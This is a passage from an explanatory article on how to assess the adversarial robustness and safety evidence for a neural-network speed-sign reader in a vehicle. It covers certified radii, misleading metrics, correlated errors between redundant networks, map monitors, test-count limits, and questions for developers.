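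Proofs around test images therefore support only a statistical claim about other images, such as the earlier estimate that at least 72% of signs are provably robust at 1/255. Like any other test result, the claim depends on how the manufacturer sampled the signs. If the sample has no signs photographed at dusk, the proofs give no information about signs at dusk.

Properties of small networks can be proved over whole regions of inputs, as the ACAS Xu proofs showed for flight conditions. Networks with a limited Lipschitz constant give a more limited guarantee, a safe radius around any input.

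However, the program that calculates this radius must be correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents such a program with a machine-checked proof that its answers are sound. While building it, the researchers found flaws in the design and code of earlier programs.

### Does proved robustness imply security?

Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply model security, for three main reasons. Practitioners have no clear criteria for comparing certification schemes. Users who hear the word "guaranteed" expect more protection than they get, which can itself create a security risk. The third reason, and the most technically interesting, is what they call the paradox of detection without distinction.

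Suppose a photograph of a 30 sign is 0.1 from the boundary between "30" and "80". An attacker who can change the photograph by up to 0.5 moves it across the boundary to 0.4 on the wrong side. The network's answer of "80" now has a safe radius of up to 0.4. If the van accepts any answer with a radius of at least 0.3, it rejects the original photograph and accepts the attacked one.

Their criticism is right about this system, but the designer can fix the system by requiring a safe radius at least as large as the attacker's budget. If the attacked photograph has a safe radius of 0.5 or more, every image within 0.5 of it gets the same answer, including the original. So if the network reads the original correctly, it also reads the attacked version correctly. In the example, the radius of 0.4 is too small, so the van rejects the false 80.

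With this protection, the van also has to reject every clean photograph with a radius below 0.5. Moving an image by 0.5 can reduce its radius by the same amount, so an attacker can still force a rejection unless the clean photograph has a radius of about 1.0 or more. The argument also assumes that the designer knows how far the attacker can move an image, which is a poor assumption for stickers.

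A more general reply is that the alternatives to proof are weaker. Brau and colleagues point out that testing against known cases gives no guarantee about changes that nobody tested. For an assessor with labelled test images, proved accuracy covers every attack within the budget, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Cullen and colleagues' objections don't remove this benefit, but they do show that an assessor should read "certified robust" as a claim about one norm and one budget, and ask separately whether real attackers keep to them.

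### Large gains that leave performance too low

In 2020, Wong and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 30.2% robust accuracy on ImageNet at a perturbation budget of 4/255. The best of the four networks Reznik and colleagues used is much larger and reaches 62.3% at the same budget, with 79.7% on clean images. Robust accuracy has doubled, but the better network still misclassifies more than a third of the attacked images. That error rate would be unacceptable in any hazard analysis of a component whose errors lead directly to harm.

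A definition of robustness that counts only the drop in accuracy can favor the worse model. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) calls a model that falls from 80% to 75% accuracy under a shift more robust than one that falls from 90% to 76%, but a driver is better off with the second, which is more accurate both with and without the shift.

Averages have a similar weakness. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, found that training methods raised the average guaranteed radius while reducing robustness on hard images. Suppose two signs have radii of 1.0 and 0.1, and a new method changes them to 1.6 and 0. The average rises from 0.55 to 0.8, but the second sign loses its guarantee. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection* (2026) recommends reporting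 error counts next to overall scores, which would reveal such a loss.

A gain can even leave the product with more errors than before. According to the completed record, adversarial training raised the sign reader's accuracy on stickered signs by 36 points and lowered it on ordinary signs in clear air by 1.1 points. If s is the share of signs with such a sticker, the trained network reads more signs correctly overall only if

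36s > 1.1(1 − s), or s > 3.0%

On almost any road the share is far smaller, so the trained network will misread more signs than its baseline. It may still be the better choice, because misreading a stickered 30 sign as 80 is more dangerous than most ordinary errors. But the manufacturer has to argue this from the harm each error causes, which the 36 points don't measure.

### From the component to the vehicle

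In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) write that an applicant has to show both that the component contributes correctly to the system's function and that it does not contribute to failures of the aircraft. Robustness results mostly concern the component's own behaviour. Whether a misreading leads to harm depends on what else is in the system.

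The easiest safeguard to add is reading each sign several times. At 130 km/h, the van takes 1.1 seconds to cover the 40 metres over which it can read a sign. A camera that takes 30 images per second captures 33 in that time, and the system can use the majority reading. If the network misread 10% of images and the errors were independent, the probability that at least 17 of the 33 were wrong would be about two in a billion.

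That number would be right only if errors were independent from one image to the next. Sensor noise changes between images, so voting removes most of the errors it causes, but a sticker is there in all 33 images. If the network's 10% error rate comes from always misreading one sign in ten, voting leaves it at 10%. Waiting for 17 images that agree also takes more than half a second, during which the van travels 20 metres. This delay hardly matters for a warning but could matter for automatic braking.

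Adding a second network helps little if it shares most of the first one's errors. Suppose two networks read every sign and the van trusts an answer only if both agree. The sticker record shows errors on 12% of signs. If the two networks failed independently at that rate, both would be wrong on 1.4% of signs. But *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that an attack built against one CIFAR-10 network reproduced 82% to 91% of its errors on four networks with the same architecture. With an overlap of 85%, both sign readers would be wrong on 10.2% of signs, compared with 12% for one network alone.

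The attack was less effective against networks with a different architecture, so a manufacturer that wants redundancy should at least vary the design. Robustness training may not help here. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), which covers 36 networks, reports that attacks built on adversarially trained networks transferred to other networks better than attacks built on ordinary ones. An attacker who gets a copy of the robust sign reader could therefore use it to build attacks that are more likely to work against the second network too.

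The problem is older than neural networks. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper about conventional programs, concludes that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very low failure rates critical systems need.

A monitor works best if it uses different information from the network. The van could compare each reading with a map. The network reads 3.1% of stickered signs as a higher limit, and if the map check catches 90% of those errors, they remain on 0.31% of stickered signs. Halving either the network's error rate or the share of errors the map check misses would halve that figure, and updating the map may be cheaper than retraining the network.

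This multiplication assumes that the attacker picks signs at random. Maps are often wrong at roadworks, where limits change from week to week, and the network misreads one in five stickered 30 signs as 80. Someone who puts stickers on 30 signs at roadworks could therefore succeed about 20% of the time, about 65 times the calculated rate. For deliberate attacks, the assessor should consider the combination of conditions in which the system is weakest, rather than the average.

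### Whether training evidence deserves credit

Should a developer's careful training process count towards approval, or should the assessor look only at how the finished network performs?

There is a simple argument for assessing only the trained network and not the process that produced it. The same recipe can produce a robust network with one seed and a fragile one with another. Conventional software engineering also has no reliable way to infer a failure rate from the quality of the development process. DO-178C gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development measures because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

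In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014), writing at the UK's defence research laboratory, also objects on practical grounds that engineers can measure software reliability in at least some cases, and that a developer who only follows a standard in those cases may miss opportunities to reduce the risk.

The other view starts from how many tests a low failure rate needs. By the 3/n rule, one failure in a million takes about 3 million failure-free tests, and one in a billion takes about 3 billion. Suppose a test van passes 200 new signs a day:

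| Permitted failure rate | Failure-free tests | One van | 100 vans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | 1.5 days |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 41 years | 150 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 41,000 years | 410 years |

Random testing can realistically support failure rates down to about one in 10,000, and engineers have used it at that level for a nuclear reactor's protection system. With a large fleet, it could conceivably support one in a million, but not one in a billion.

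Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". Aviation nevertheless uses software whose failure could be catastrophic, so part of the argument for it must rest on something other than testing. In practice, that has been disciplined development, with reviews, tracing and structural coverage. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, accept that process evidence has a role but call for more rigour in its use.

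There is a sensible way to give credit for process in conventional software. A short program may contain no faults at all. Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that it has none, thanks to careful development, and tests show that any remaining faults would cause a failure at most once in 10,000 uses. The probability of failure is then at most

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001

or one in a million, from a test that could only support one in 10,000 by itself.

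This reasoning fails for most learned components because they are known to make errors. The van's sign reader gets 3.1% of signs wrong in clear air. In a test with 3 million signs it would make about 93,000 errors, and no training process, however good, can reduce that to one. The first factor in the calculation is therefore 1 instead of 0.01, so the quality of the process does not lower the result. The exception is a network small enough for engineers to prove the required property over its whole domain, because such a network could have no faults of this kind.

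The product-only view is right that training evidence should not lower the estimated failure rate of a learned component. But test results mean little without some knowledge of the process that produced the component. Training evidence deserves credit for making the test results believable, because the assessor needs the training record to know that no test signs leaked into the training data, that the developer didn't pick the best of twenty results, and that the attack had a fair chance of succeeding. If the system needs a failure rate far below what tests can show, its design has to make up the difference, for example with a monitor that doesn't rely on the camera.

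How much evidence is enough remains an open question. Agogino and colleagues list what an applicant could provide at each step, but explicitly leave aside how much a component of a given criticality would need.

### Questions for the developer

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) argue in *Assurance 2.0* that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its opposite. Suppose an assessor considers a network equally likely to be robust or fragile. A robust network would pass a certain attack test 95% of the time, and a fragile one would pass 80% of the time because the attack is weak. A pass then raises the probability that the network is robust from 50% to only 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54%. If a stronger attack cuts the pass rate for fragile networks to 10% and leaves the rate for robust ones at 95%, a pass raises the probability to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) = 90%.

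An assessor can apply this test through questions like these:

| Question | Answer that should lower confidence |
|---|---|
| Which disturbances in the ODD did you never test? | "None, because robustness carries over" |
| What happens just beyond the required limit, and when two disturbances occur together? | "The requirement doesn't ask for that" |
| How would a network that you know to be fragile do in this test? | "We only ran it on the new network" |
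| What exactly does the proof cover? | "The model is certified robust", with no norm, budget or share of inputs |
| How many errors of each kind remain? | "Accuracy improved by 36 points" |
| Does the network make more errors than its baseline on ordinary inputs? | "Only slightly", with no estimate of how common attacks are |
| What does the vehicle do if every image for a full second is wrong? | "Voting takes care of that" |
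| Which errors do the network and its backup share? | "They are separate networks, so they fail independently" |
| When did you set the pass level, and who ran the tests? | "After the first results", or "the team that trained it" |
| What finding would make you withdraw the claim? | "We can't think of one" |

*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, grades evidence by how independent its producers are from the people who built the system, starting with the developers and then a separate team under the same management. Independence doesn't guarantee a correct result, and a good internal team may attack the network harder than an outside laboratory with a fixed list of tests. But developers want their network to pass, so it makes more sense to pay for a tester with no stake in the result when the possible harm is more serious.

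A bad answer does not prove that the component is unsafe. *R-BED* classifies a claim without adequate evidence as unresolved, and warns against treating an unresolved claim as safe. The assessor can then ask for the missing test or approve less than the developer wanted. For example, if the manufacturer has good evidence for stickers in clear air but none for stickers in fog, the approval could require the van to switch off the sign reader when the map and the camera disagree in fog. It could also exclude fog from the approved conditions until somebody has done the test.
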